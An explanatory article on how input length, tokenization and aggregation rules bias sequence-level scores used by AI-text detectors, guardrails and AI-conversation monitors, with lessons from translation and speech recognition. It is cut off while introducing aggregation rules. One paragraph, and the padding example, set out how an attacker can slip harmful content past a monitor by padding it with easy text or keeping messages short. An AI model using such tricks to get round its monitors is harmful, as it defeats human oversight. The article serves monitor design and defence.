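# Length and other nuisance confounds in sequence-level safety and detection scores

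## How length affects a score computed over a sequence

A sequence score is a single number that stands for a whole text, recording or conversation. Detectors of AI-written text and synthetic speech produce such scores, as do guardrails (separate models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) and the monitors that AI developers run over conversations with their systems. These detectors flag inputs that score above a threshold. The score nearly always also depends on things it wasn't meant to measure, such as the length of the input, the amount of silence in a recording, or the genre or language of a text. Length is the easiest of these to analyze because much of its influence follows from arithmetic.

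Scores for text usually start from a language model's token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. This product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum is the text's log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of about 0.14 contributes −2 to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1 contributes 0. Perplexity, another common score, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. An aggregation rule is the way a designer combines token scores into one number, such as by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and length affects the result differently under each rule.

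### The basic measures

Suppose a monitor scores ten conversations. Five contain a request for help with a crime and score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3. The five harmless ones score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 4.5, the monitor flags four of the five harmful conversations, so its recall (or true-positive rate) is 80%. It also flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 60%.

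Every threshold gives a different pair of numbers, so researchers also report measures that do not depend on choosing one. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. In this example, the harmful conversation scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation, so the AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for chance. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and misses are equally frequent. Here it is 20%, at a threshold of 4.5.

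None of these measures involves length. If the harmful conversations in the test were longer than the harmless ones, a monitor that only counted words could also score 0.88 or higher.

### Sums drift

A text's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so each added token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. If tokens have an average log-probability of −2, a 10-token text has a log-likelihood of about −20 and a 100-token text about −200. A threshold of −100 would then separate texts shorter than about 50 tokens from longer ones, largely regardless of their content.

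The drift can easily hide a real difference. Suppose machine-written text averages −1.8 per token and human text averages −2. At 100 tokens, the sums are −180 and −200. But a human text of 90 tokens also sums to −180, so shortening the human text by a tenth changes the score as much as replacing it with machine-written text of the original length.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) regressed several uncertainty scores on output length, using outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on translation, summarization and arithmetic problems. The score based on the probability of the whole output showed more uncertainty for longer outputs, as expected mathematically.

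How fast the sum drifts with length depends on the average token score. If a designer subtracts a reference value from each token's score so that harmless text averages zero, the sum for harmless text stays centered on zero at any length. Its spread still grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens.

### Means scatter when texts are short

Dividing a summed score by the number of tokens removes its drift with length and leaves only sampling error, provided that token scores have the same distribution at every position. If token scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the mean of n of them has variance σ²/n. But the scores of neighboring tokens are not independent. For example, a passage on an obscure subject makes many tokens in a row hard to predict. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, therefore write the variance as σ²/(ρn), where ρ lies between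 0 and 1 and corrects for the dependence. In their simulation, each token's deviation carries over 0.3 of the previous token's deviation, which gives ρ = (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.54. With that ρ, 200 tokens estimate the mean about as precisely as 108 independent ones.

With σ = 3 and the same ρ, the mean has a standard deviation of about 1.3 for a 10-token text, 0.41 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 1,000 tokens. The highest and lowest averages in a collection of texts of different lengths will therefore tend to come from the shortest texts. If nothing else changes with length, a threshold set on long human texts will flag a larger share of short ones. Janga and Zhan derive a formula for this increase.

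They also scored real human passages with GPT-2, an early language model. The standard deviation of the mean log-probability fell from 1.37 at 10 tokens to 0.42 at 200, a factor of 3.3, whereas the square-root rule predicts about 4.5. A likely reason is that human texts do not share one true average. Some are denser than others, and adding more text does not remove that difference. The rule therefore probably understates the scatter among long texts.

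### The average itself changes along the text

A language model predicts better the more it has already read. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) includes a fit in which prediction error falls as a power law with a token's position. More recent papers measure how far the fall continues. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured code length, which is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. On web text, it kept falling out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested four models on books and scientific documents and found that code length kept falling at every context length measured. Each doubling of the context reduced it by roughly a fifth less than the doubling before.

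Lufkin and colleagues also placed the same amount of preceding text before passages from different parts of a document, and the results were nearly the same wherever the passage stood. Position therefore matters because it determines how much context a passage has. If a system cuts a long document into pieces and scores each one without the text before it, the opening of every piece will be hard to predict.

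Length has a very large effect on the scores of short texts. In Janga and Zhan's GPT-2 scores, human passages averaged −5.48 per token at 10 tokens and −3.46 at 200, while machine-written passages averaged −5.35 and −3.00. The human average rose by about 2 between 10 and 200 tokens, but the difference between human and machine averages at 200 tokens was less than 0.5. On average, 10-token machine passages therefore scored as far less machine-like than 200-token human passages.

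The effect matters less among long documents. Lufkin and colleagues report that code length varies many times more between documents and passages than with context for any one passage. The curve also depends on the kind of text. In Scheibner and colleagues' data, poems were harder to predict throughout and seemed to reach a real plateau. Lufkin and colleagues found that for computer code, the benefit of each doubling stayed flat at first instead of shrinking. A correction fitted to web pages would presumably be wrong for poems and computer code.

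Model-generated text shows a similar pattern. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, found that tokens later in a response receive higher probabilities, as do tokens further from the last punctuation mark, which gives longer responses an advantage when averages are compared. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty falls over the course of a worked solution, whether or not the solution is correct. This may explain an otherwise surprising result from Vashurin and colleagues. Perplexity and average token entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token, regardless of which token follows) both fell as outputs grew longer, even though both measures already divide by length.

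Some scores do not show the trend. Binoculars, a detector that compares the perplexities of two related models, averaged 0.899 on human text at every length Janga and Zhan tested, perhaps because context helps both models about equally. Its scores for short texts were still scattered around that average.

### Maxima grow with the number of draws

Some monitors take the highest token, sentence or turn score as the score of the whole, on the reasoning that one dangerous passage is enough. A longer input gives more chances for a high value, even when all of it is harmless. For independent scores from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum of n draws is

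n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative distribution. This is a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). Its value is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100, according to the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For 1,000 draws, an approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives 3.24.

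Even that seemingly slow growth causes many more false alarms on long texts. If each token in a harmless text independently has probability q of exceeding the threshold, a text of n tokens sets off a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.001, that probability is 1% for 10 tokens, 9.5% for 100, and 63% for 1,000.

Real token scores differ from this model because dependence between neighbors reduces the effective number of draws, which slows the growth of the maximum, while heavier tails speed it up. Scheibner and colleagues found a nearly exponential tail toward large code lengths. For a purely exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected maximum is about 2.9 for 10 draws, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. A score based on the single most surprising token should be closer to these figures than to those for a normal distribution.

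### Why one division cannot remove all four effects

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. They took 24 short factual questions, each with a fixed correct or incorrect answer from the model Gemma 4. Between question and answer they inserted a count ("1, 2, 3" and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens, and checked each time that the model's preferred answer stayed the same. The count changed nothing relevant to the answer's reliability, but on the same text, summed scores rose steadily while averaged scores fell toward the low value typical of counting.

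A score that used only the first scored token hardly changed with length, but this doesn't show that it is a good detector. On the real benchmarks, it predicted Gemma 4's errors with an AUROC of 50.3%, which is chance, so it may be insensitive to length only because it contains little information of any kind.

The obvious way to correct for length is to divide the score by some power of the length, n. The table shows the resulting scores for independent tokens with an average score of −2 and a standard deviation of 3. The number after ± is the standard deviation of the resulting score. The last column shows the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, also divided by n.

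| Tokens (n) | Sum | Sum ÷ √n | Sum ÷ n | Expected maximum ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 ± 9.5 | −6.3 ± 3 | −2 ± 0.95 | 0.154 |
| 100 | −200 ± 30 | −20 ± 3 | −2 ± 0.30 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | −2,000 ± 95 | −63 ± 3 | −2 ± 0.09 | 0.003 |

Dividing the sum of n token scores by nᵃ leaves an average proportional to n¹⁻ᵃ and a spread proportional to n^(½−a). Dividing by n therefore keeps the average constant but shrinks the spread as n grows, while dividing by √n keeps the spread constant but lets the average drift. No value of a keeps both constant unless the average token score is zero. The maximum token score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n, so dividing it by n overcorrects badly and makes long inputs look safer than short ones.

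A better correction subtracts nμ from the sum, where μ is the average token score of harmless text, and divides the result by σ√(n/ρ). Under the model's assumptions, this gives harmless texts the same average and spread at every length. But it requires knowing μ and σ for the population in question, and μ changes along the text because tokens become more predictable with context. The shape of that curve depends on the genre and the scoring model. Scores for the kind of text the detector is looking for still move further from zero in proportion to √n, as they should, because longer text provides more evidence. In the simulation by Janga and Zhan, machine tokens scored a quarter of a standard deviation above human ones. Recall rose from 4.3% at 10 tokens to 60.2% at 200, with the threshold set separately for each length to give 1% false positives.

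### Nuisance variable, confound or information

Whether it is a fault for a score to vary with length depends on how length relates to the label, which is the property the detector is supposed to find. A nuisance variable affects the score but is not itself that property. If harmful and harmless conversations have the same distribution of lengths, length is only a nuisance variable, which adds scatter to the score and usually lowers the AUROC. A confound is a nuisance variable that is also associated with the label in the data. If the harmful conversations in a test set are long because of how they were collected, a length-dependent score will look better than it is, and the advantage will vanish on data from other sources. In other cases length carries real information, because whatever makes an item positive also tends to make it longer or shorter.

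Vashurin and colleagues found that the relationship between output length and quality depended on the task. In translation, quality mostly did not vary with length, so the trend in the uncertainty scores was spurious. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy fell as answers grew longer, which makes sense if harder problems need more steps and each step can introduce an error. For one-sentence summaries of news articles, quality rose slightly with length. Removing all dependence on length from the scores would therefore suit translation but discard useful information about quality in the other two tasks.

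Removing the effect of length from a score can discard considerable information about whether an answer is correct. Braun and colleagues found that on four benchmarks, the median reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long when the answer was wrong. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of about 68% to 70% on the three models they tested, and on Gemma 4 it did better than the average log-probability. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports higher AUROCs for competition mathematics, where output length separated right from wrong answers at 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. On multiple-choice questions the range was 0.521 to 0.798.

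In the same study, the AUROC of length fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220, when Althoubi moved from the mathematics benchmark to four others. In six of the models, it fell by more than the AUROC of any other signal. The relationship between length and accuracy also differs between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, peaked at 93.3% among its shorter-than-average solutions to mathematics problems and dropped to 44.4% in the longest tenth. For a Qwen3 model trained to reason at length, accuracy in the longest tenth was 84.4%, only a few points below its best. Treating long answers as suspect would work for DeepSeek-R1 but be nearly useless for the Qwen3 model. Length can be informative, but mainly about a particular model on a particular task, and outside those conditions it behaves much like a confound.

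Length can also confound features that seem to measure something else. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's solutions, and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that output length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Longer solutions contain more hedging words, so the original count reflected length rather than doubt.

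All of this evidence comes from settings where nobody was trying to influence the score. In security, the author of an input often chooses its length and may know or guess the aggregation rule. An attacker can lower a mean score by surrounding a harmful passage with ordinary text. If the operator has raised the threshold for short inputs because their scores vary more, the attacker can keep each message short. Adding text cannot lower a maximum, but if the operator raises the threshold for long inputs to avoid false alarms, the attacker can pad a harmful passage to get the higher threshold. Even a real association between length and harm is weak protection, because an attacker who learns that harmful requests tend to be long can write a short one.

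## Choosing a length normalization: experience from translation and speech recognition

Machine translation researchers encountered length effects well before anyone monitored conversations with AI systems. The neural translation systems of the 2010s chose among candidate outputs of different lengths by comparing their log-likelihoods, and the systems' designers tested most of the obvious corrections for length. Their results apply only partly to detectors. A translation system compares candidates for one source sentence, whose length indicates roughly how long the output should be, whereas a detector applies one threshold to unrelated texts and usually has no such guide.

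### Why summed scores favor short outputs

A translation model produces its output one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, too many sentences are possible to score them all, so most systems used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of partial translations (the beam size). At each step it extends every partial translation with every possible next token, adds that token's log-probability to the running sum, and keeps the translations with the highest sums. A translation is complete when it ends with an end-of-sentence token. Greedy search is beam search with a beam size of 1.

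A wider beam finds translations with higher log-likelihoods, but these aren't always better translations. In an English–German test in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, quality peaked at a beam size of 10 and then fell as the outputs became too short. According to *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, short sentences tend to have the highest summed log-likelihoods, and a wider beam is better at finding them.

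Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation. Because the sum of token log-probabilities can only fall as a translation grows, their algorithm could discard any partial translation that scored below the best complete one. When they translated 2,169 English sentences into German, the highest-scoring output was the empty translation for 51.8% of them. The exact search got 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with human translations. Beam search with a beam of 10 got 30.3, but only because it missed the highest-scoring output for 57.7% of the sentences.

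The empty translation scored highest for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. Setting a minimum length did not fix this. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the highest-scoring outputs were only a little longer than that.

A perfect model would not favor translations that are too short, even though each added word can only lower a translation's probability. Human translators almost never leave a sentence blank, so the model would give the empty translation a probability of practically zero, and longer translations would beat it. In *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) tried to explain why real models do favor short outputs. They had seen the problem in a system that suggested chat replies, which kept favoring short ones even after training on billions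 of examples.

Their explanation starts from local normalization, which means that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one at each step. Suppose the correct reply is long and a wrong reply has only one token. Let m_L be the difference in log-probability between the correct first token and the wrong one, and m_R the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct reply's remaining tokens. The correct reply wins only if m_L + m_R is positive. With two possible first tokens, training minimizes

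log(1 + e^(−m_L)) − m_R.

The first term flattens out once m_L is positive, so increasing m_L further gains little, and regularization (a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small) keeps it modest. But m_R is negative and falls with every token. It falls fastest where several replies are equally good, since "I am good" and "I am great" must share the probability. If m_L is 2 and each later token has a probability of 0.8, nine later tokens are enough for the wrong reply to win.

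Sountsov and Sarawagi tested this on artificial sequences in which the most likely correct sequence had a probability of 0.54 at every length and the wrong one had 0.4. With mild regularization, the locally normalized model failed to separate the two once the correct sequence had more than two tokens. Without regularization, it learned the same margin as a model that scores whole sequences and normalizes once over all of them. The bias therefore comes from imperfect training under local normalization, not from multiplying token probabilities in itself.

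Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace length bias to label bias, an older problem with models that decide step by step. Their toy system translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word. After "a", it divides the probability among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while after "an" all of it goes to "autogyro". If "a" has a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4, the three good translations get 0.2 each and "an autogyro" wins with 0.4. The end-of-sentence token is an extreme case, because nothing follows it and its probability is never divided. If the model slightly overestimates the chance of stopping immediately, later steps cannot correct the error.

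In one of Murray and Chiang's real examples, a nine-word sentence about Olympic rowing, the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a beam of any ordinary size dropped it. By the third step, the correct translation's score had fallen below the empty translation's.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, dispute this diagnosis. They argue that label bias affects models that see their input piece by piece, whereas a standard translation model sees the whole source sentence from the start. They attribute the problem to searching for the single most likely output. An empty translation with a probability of 1% can be the most likely output if the other 99% is spread over thousands of reasonable translations. When they drew translations at random from their models, the lengths matched those of human translations reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually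 too short. On held-out data, 1,000 random draws covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair.

The sampling results are good evidence that a model's probabilities can be roughly right about length even when its top-scoring output is far too short. But the sum is still a poor measure of quality, because when many wordings are equally good, each has a tiny probability, and a longer text usually allows more wordings. A threshold on the sum has this problem even though a detector does no search.

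These results are now mostly of historical interest for text generation. Beam search with a length correction was still typical in translation when *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) appeared. Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. Shi and colleagues list temperature sampling and nucleus sampling among the current methods for large language models. Both draw each token at random from an adjusted version of the model's probabilities and never compare finished outputs. The length problem returns whenever a system ranks finished responses by probability or compares a response's score with a threshold.

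### The corrections

Let s be the log-likelihood of an output and n its number of tokens. The simplest correction is the average,

s / n.

Translation researchers borrowed the practice of dividing a sequence's score by its length n from work on recognizing chords in audio. According to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), it became the most widely used correction because it has no parameter to tune. Murray and Chiang consider this a drawback, because dividing by n changes the model and nobody retrains anything to fit the change.

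Google's engineers began with the average and then tried dividing by nᵃ, for which values of a between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked best. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) settled on

s / ((5 + n) / 6)ᵃ.

An exponent of 0 gives the plain sum. The added 5 weakens the correction for short outputs. Going from 5 to 12 tokens multiplies the divisor by 2.4ᵃ under the simple power but only by 1.7ᵃ under Google's version. The only argument for this formula was that it gave better translations on development data.

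The same system added a coverage term to the score. For each output word, the model distributes a total attention weight of 1 over the source words. The term adds up the weight that each source word received over the whole translation, caps it at 1, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the sum of these logarithms by a constant β. A source word that received a total of 0.1 lowers the score by 2.3β, and one that received 1 or more doesn't lower it. The term penalizes the omission of source words directly instead of treating a short translation as a sign of omission.

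On English–French development data, the uncorrected system had a BLEU score of 30.3. The best length penalty without the coverage term raised it to 31.2, and the coverage term without a length penalty raised it to 31.4. No combination of the two exceeded 31.4. With the length weight α and the coverage weight β both set to 1, the score was 27.2, lower than with no correction. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), however, reports that adding a coverage term to a sufficiently large length penalty gave no gain in its systems.

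After Google trained its model further with reinforcement learning on a measure of translation quality, the best length-normalization settings gained only about 0.2 points. The engineers' explanation was that the model had already learned not to leave out parts of the source text. A detector's length correction may similarly become obsolete when its operator replaces the scoring model.

A word reward adds a constant for every token:

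s + γn.

The reward works on unfinished outputs, so it fits easily into beam search. The score s + γn is the sum of (log-probability + γ) over the tokens, so a token raises it only if its log-probability is above −γ. This is the same idea as centering the scores of harmless text on zero, with −γ as the reference value.

Without a limit, the reward favors any output that continues with tokens that are easy to predict. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* describes a bounded reward that stops growing at an expected length, which is the source length times the usual ratio of target to source words. The paper also proposes predicting the right length from the source sentence. A related method from the 2017 tutorial multiplies the probability of the output by the probability of its length given the source length. All of these methods need an estimate of how long the output should be.

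Zhou, Schlüter and Ney (2020), in *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias*, obtained such an estimate from the search itself. At each step n, they compute eₙ, the share of the beam's total probability that belongs to transcripts ending at that step. A transcript that ends at step N then gets the score

(its share of the beam's probability at step N) × (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_(N−1)).

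A transcript that stops too early has a small share because it competes with many unfinished transcripts that are more probable. One that stops too late has a reasonable share, but the product is small because the correct transcripts have already ended. The method's main attraction is that it adds no parameters to tune. However, it needs a beam of competing outputs, and a detector that receives one finished text has no other outputs to compare it with.

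### The same two outputs under each rule

Suppose output A has 5 tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each, and output B has 12 tokens with −0.3 each. Ranking by the sum of log-probabilities favors A (−2.5 versus −3.6) because it has fewer tokens, but ranking by the average favors B (−0.3 versus −0.5).

Under the other rules, the winner depends on the parameter. A word reward must make up a difference of 1.1 over B's seven extra tokens, so it favors B only above 1.1/7, or about 0.157 per token. Under the Google penalty, B wins when 1.7ᵃ exceeds 3.6/2.5 = 1.44, so the exponent must be above about 0.69. Google normally used an exponent of 0.2 together with its coverage term. At that value, the length penalty alone still leaves A ahead.

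Adding 20 very predictable tokens to A, each with a log-probability of −0.05, raises its average from −0.5 to −0.14, well above B's, although the original five tokens are no better. The added tokens could be a stock phrase repeated several times.

| Score | A | B | A with 20 easy tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.50 | −3.60 | −3.50 |
| Average | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| Google penalty, exponent 0.2 | −2.26 | −2.92 | −2.54 |
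| Google penalty, exponent 1 | −1.50 | −1.27 | −0.70 |
| Reward of 0.2 per token | −1.50 | −1.20 | 1.50 |
| Reward of 0.2, for at most 12 tokens | −1.50 | −1.20 | −1.10 |

The padding lowers A's score under the sum and the weak Google penalty, and raises it under the other rules. With an uncapped reward of 0.2, each easy token adds 0.15, so the score can grow without limit. With the cap, only the first seven added tokens receive the reward, and each later one lowers the score by 0.05. The padded A still scores slightly higher than B under the cap.

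No choice of parameter fixes this, because a correction strong enough to make B beat A also means that adding easy tokens raises a score. Under the Google penalty, the padding already raises A's score at an exponent of about 0.31, less than half the exponent B needs to win. In translation, this mattered only when a model happened to produce such padding, but an attacker can add it on purpose.

### Division by length against a word reward

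Murray and Chiang compared the average with a tuned reward in four translation settings. To tune the reward, they raised γ in proportion to the difference when the system's translations were shorter than the human ones, and lowered it when the translations were longer. The tuning needed only about 1,000 sentences. The table gives their BLEU scores for the widest beam in each setting, and for a beam of 10 in Russian–English.

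| Setting | Beam size | No correction | Divided by length | Word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English | 10 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| Russian–English | 1,000 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| German–English | 75 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| French–English | 200 | 19.4 | 30.7 | 29.8 |
| English–French | 200 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Either correction removed nearly all the damage from wide beams. In Russian–English with a beam of 1,000, the uncorrected system returned an empty translation for 37.3% of the sentences, and its outputs averaged less than a third of the length of the human translations. Each correction brought the average length to within 2% of the human translations.

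The two corrections gave similar results. Murray and Chiang favor the reward, partly because it did slightly better on METEOR, another automatic quality measure, and partly because BLEU is slightly biased toward short translations. But the METEOR differences were mostly 0.1 or 0.2 points at normal beam sizes, and in German–English the reward scored lower. A stronger, theoretical argument for the reward is that it has a parameter its designer can fit to data.

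The reward's main weakness is that γ has to be fitted. The best γ for a beam of 10 was 1.20 for French–English and 0.353 for English–French, although the two systems had the same architecture and training data. A token therefore had to have a probability above about 0.30 to raise the score in French–English, but above about 0.70 in English–French. The best value also changed with the beam size and the amount of training data. When Murray and Chiang varied γ between 0 and 1.2, BLEU changed by more than 4.5 points in Russian–English and more than 5 in German–English. A detector's reference value is likely to be at least as sensitive, since it has to suit texts that vary much more than translations between two fixed languages.

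A score can also produce outputs of the right length without selecting the best translations. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated their exact search with scores divided by length, on the roughly half of their test set where this slower search was feasible. The outputs had about the right length, and BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4, but ordinary beam search with a beam of 10 and no length correction reached 37.0 on the same sentences. When they fixed the output length to that of the human translation and searched for the highest sum of log-probabilities, BLEU was 37.9. Sums and averages rank outputs of the same length identically, so the 1.5-point gap between the two exact searches came from comparing averages across different lengths.

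### From missing words to repeated ones in speech recognition

Speech recognition systems adopted the architecture of translation systems and, with it, their length problem. Zhou and colleagues tested their system on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. On the harder development recordings, beam search without length correction had an error rate of 11.1% with a beam of 64 and 32.0% with a beam of 5,000. The number of missing words rose from 1,300 to 13,500, and the average transcript shrank to 13.2 words, compared with 17.8 in the correct transcripts.

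They then added division by length and a rule that let a transcript end only if the end token scored well enough against the alternatives. At a beam of 64, the error rate fell to 7.5%. At 5,000 it was 15.7%. Few words were now missing, but the number of extra words had risen from 600 to 4,600. Zhou and colleagues' own method had an error rate of 7.2% at both beam sizes. They do not present it as a complete solution, since its score approaches the original probability again with an extremely wide beam and little pruning.

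One of their examples shows the overcorrection. The correct transcript was "Glorious London", with a sum of −10.55 and an average of −3.52. With the wide beam, the corrected search chose a transcript that began with "Zarathustra" and then repeated "de l'oiseau" four times. Its sum was far worse, at −111.39, but its average was better, at −3.28. These figures imply about 3 tokens for the correct transcript and 34 for the other. This is a real example of the padded output A, because once a phrase has started to repeat, each further repetition is easy for the model to predict.

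Unfamiliar audio can set off such loops even without a wide beam. Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, tested a model trained only on LibriSpeech with 39,323 short clips of everyday British conversation. For 170 clips, it produced transcripts of at least 200 characters, mostly repetitions, and some exceeded 600. An older type of recognizer, which steps through the audio in order, produced no transcripts of 200 characters or more.

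Keung and colleagues had used the Google penalty with an exponent of 1. Changing the beam size between 1 and 16 did not affect the repetitions, but lowering the exponent reduced them. At 0.6, only 26 of the 170 clips still gave overlong transcripts, and at 0 only 11 did. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers had selected clips that failed at an exponent of 1, and other clips may have failed at the lower exponents. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0 also raised the error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.7% to 6.7%.

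Keung and colleagues got much better results by using a separate model to predict each transcript's length from the audio, then cutting the transcript off at 1.3 times that length. Only 10 of the 170 overlong transcripts remained, and the LibriSpeech error rate did not change. The duration and sound of a recording limit how many words it can contain, and this information does not come from the token probabilities. A safety monitor rarely has comparable information, because a harmless conversation can be almost any length.

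Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows and first chooses the most probable tokens. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, the system tries again with more randomness if the average log-probability is below −1 or if the gzip compression ratio of the text is above 2.4. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with gzip, a common file compression program.

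Each condition catches failures that the other can miss. A low average flags text to which the model assigned low probability throughout. A repetitive loop can easily pass that test because its tokens are so predictable, but the same predictability makes it compress very well, so the compression test catches it. The fixed windows also keep the transcripts within a limited range of lengths, which makes a single threshold on the average more reasonable.

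Whisper's paper offers little evidence for the pairing beyond this logic. When the developers added the retry rule to beam search, the reported error rates on seven sets of long recordings did not change. The average log-probability was more useful when combined with Whisper's estimated probability that a window contains no speech. That estimate was not reliable enough alone, so the developers required it to exceed 0.6 while the average log-probability was below −1. With this rule, the mean error rate over the seven sets fell from 10.6% to 10.2%.

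### Where averages mislead

A model cascade resembles a monitor more than a translation system does, because it compares scores across unrelated inputs. A small model answers first, and the system passes the question to a larger model if the small one's confidence is below a threshold. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, tested the sum and the average as measures of confidence with two sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of open language models.

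On French–English translation, scoring by the sum passed on mostly long outputs, as expected. Scoring by the average reversed the effect of length and passed on too many short outputs. Gupta and colleagues also found that the small model's token probabilities rose with position, which lowers the average of a short output even if the translation is good.

Length was also informative in that dataset because the longest outputs often contained repetitions and were of lower quality, so a system had good reason to pass some of them on. Gupta and colleagues measured answer quality across all possible thresholds and compared it with passing on questions at random. The sum did 2.8% better than random, and the average did 1.0% worse. On TriviaQA, the sum did 13.1% worse than random, and the average did 3.6% better. Over all 17 datasets, the sum did better on nine and the average on four, with four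 ties, though many of the differences were tiny. A designer cannot tell in advance which of the two will work. A small model trained on the whole distribution of token probabilities was more reliable than either.

Shi and colleagues tried to correct for position directly. They multiply the probability of the token at position i by exp(−βᵢ), where

βᵢ = b₁i + b₂d,

and d is the distance from the last punctuation mark that ended a sentence. They also cap the result so that very confident tokens count for less. On the logarithmic scale, this subtracts an amount that grows in a straight line with position. But token log-probabilities rise ever more slowly, so a slope that fits the first hundred tokens would probably penalize the thousandth far too much. Regression of the score on length can fit a curve instead.

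Even the token count n depends on how the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits each word. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, encountered this problem while testing influence functions, which estimate which training examples are responsible for a model's output. Their tokenizer splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one. Suppose two sentences are identical except for that word, and both have a log-likelihood of −15. If the sentence with "even" has six tokens, its average is −2.5 per token. The sentence with "only" has seven tokens and an average of −2.14, so it scores higher although the two are equally probable.

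Averaging can strongly favor longer sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether models gave a higher score to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore". Their largest model chose correctly in 86% of pairs by the sum and 99% by the average. A model trained on the same data, but without any sentences showing this use of negation, chose correctly in 54% by the sum and 91% by the average. The grammatical sentence is the longer one, so the average favored it whether or not the model had seen the construction.

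With reflexive pronouns, the sum gave 75.0% accuracy and the average gave 62.1%. The tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens and leaves the other reflexive pronouns whole. The same test on two sizes of GPT-2, which has a different tokenizer, gave identical accuracies for the sum and the average, presumably because both sentences in each pair had the same number of tokens.

The tokenizer's design can therefore change which of two texts scores higher. The problem should be worse for a detector that handles several languages, since many tokenizers split some languages into much smaller pieces than others. Dividing by the number of characters would avoid dependence on the tokenizer, but a sentence about Stockholm would still get a larger divisor than the same sentence about Paris.

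## Combining token scores when inputs are long

A monitor can score every token that an AI system reads or writes. The method that needs the least compute is an activation probe, a small classifier applied to the monitored model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally for each token. The model computes these anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), probes are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of slower reviews by language models.

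The designer of a monitor still has to combine the token scores into one decision. Inputs can range from ten tokens to a million, and the harmful part may be a single sentence, so the aggregation rule matters far more in monitoring than in translation.

### The rules

Let sₜ be the score of token t in an input of n tokens. The simplest rules for combining these scores are the mean, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n; the last token's score, sₙ; and the maximum, max sₜ. The last token's score can reflect earlier text too, because a token's activations depend on the text before it.

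An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running score that gradually forgets earlier tokens:

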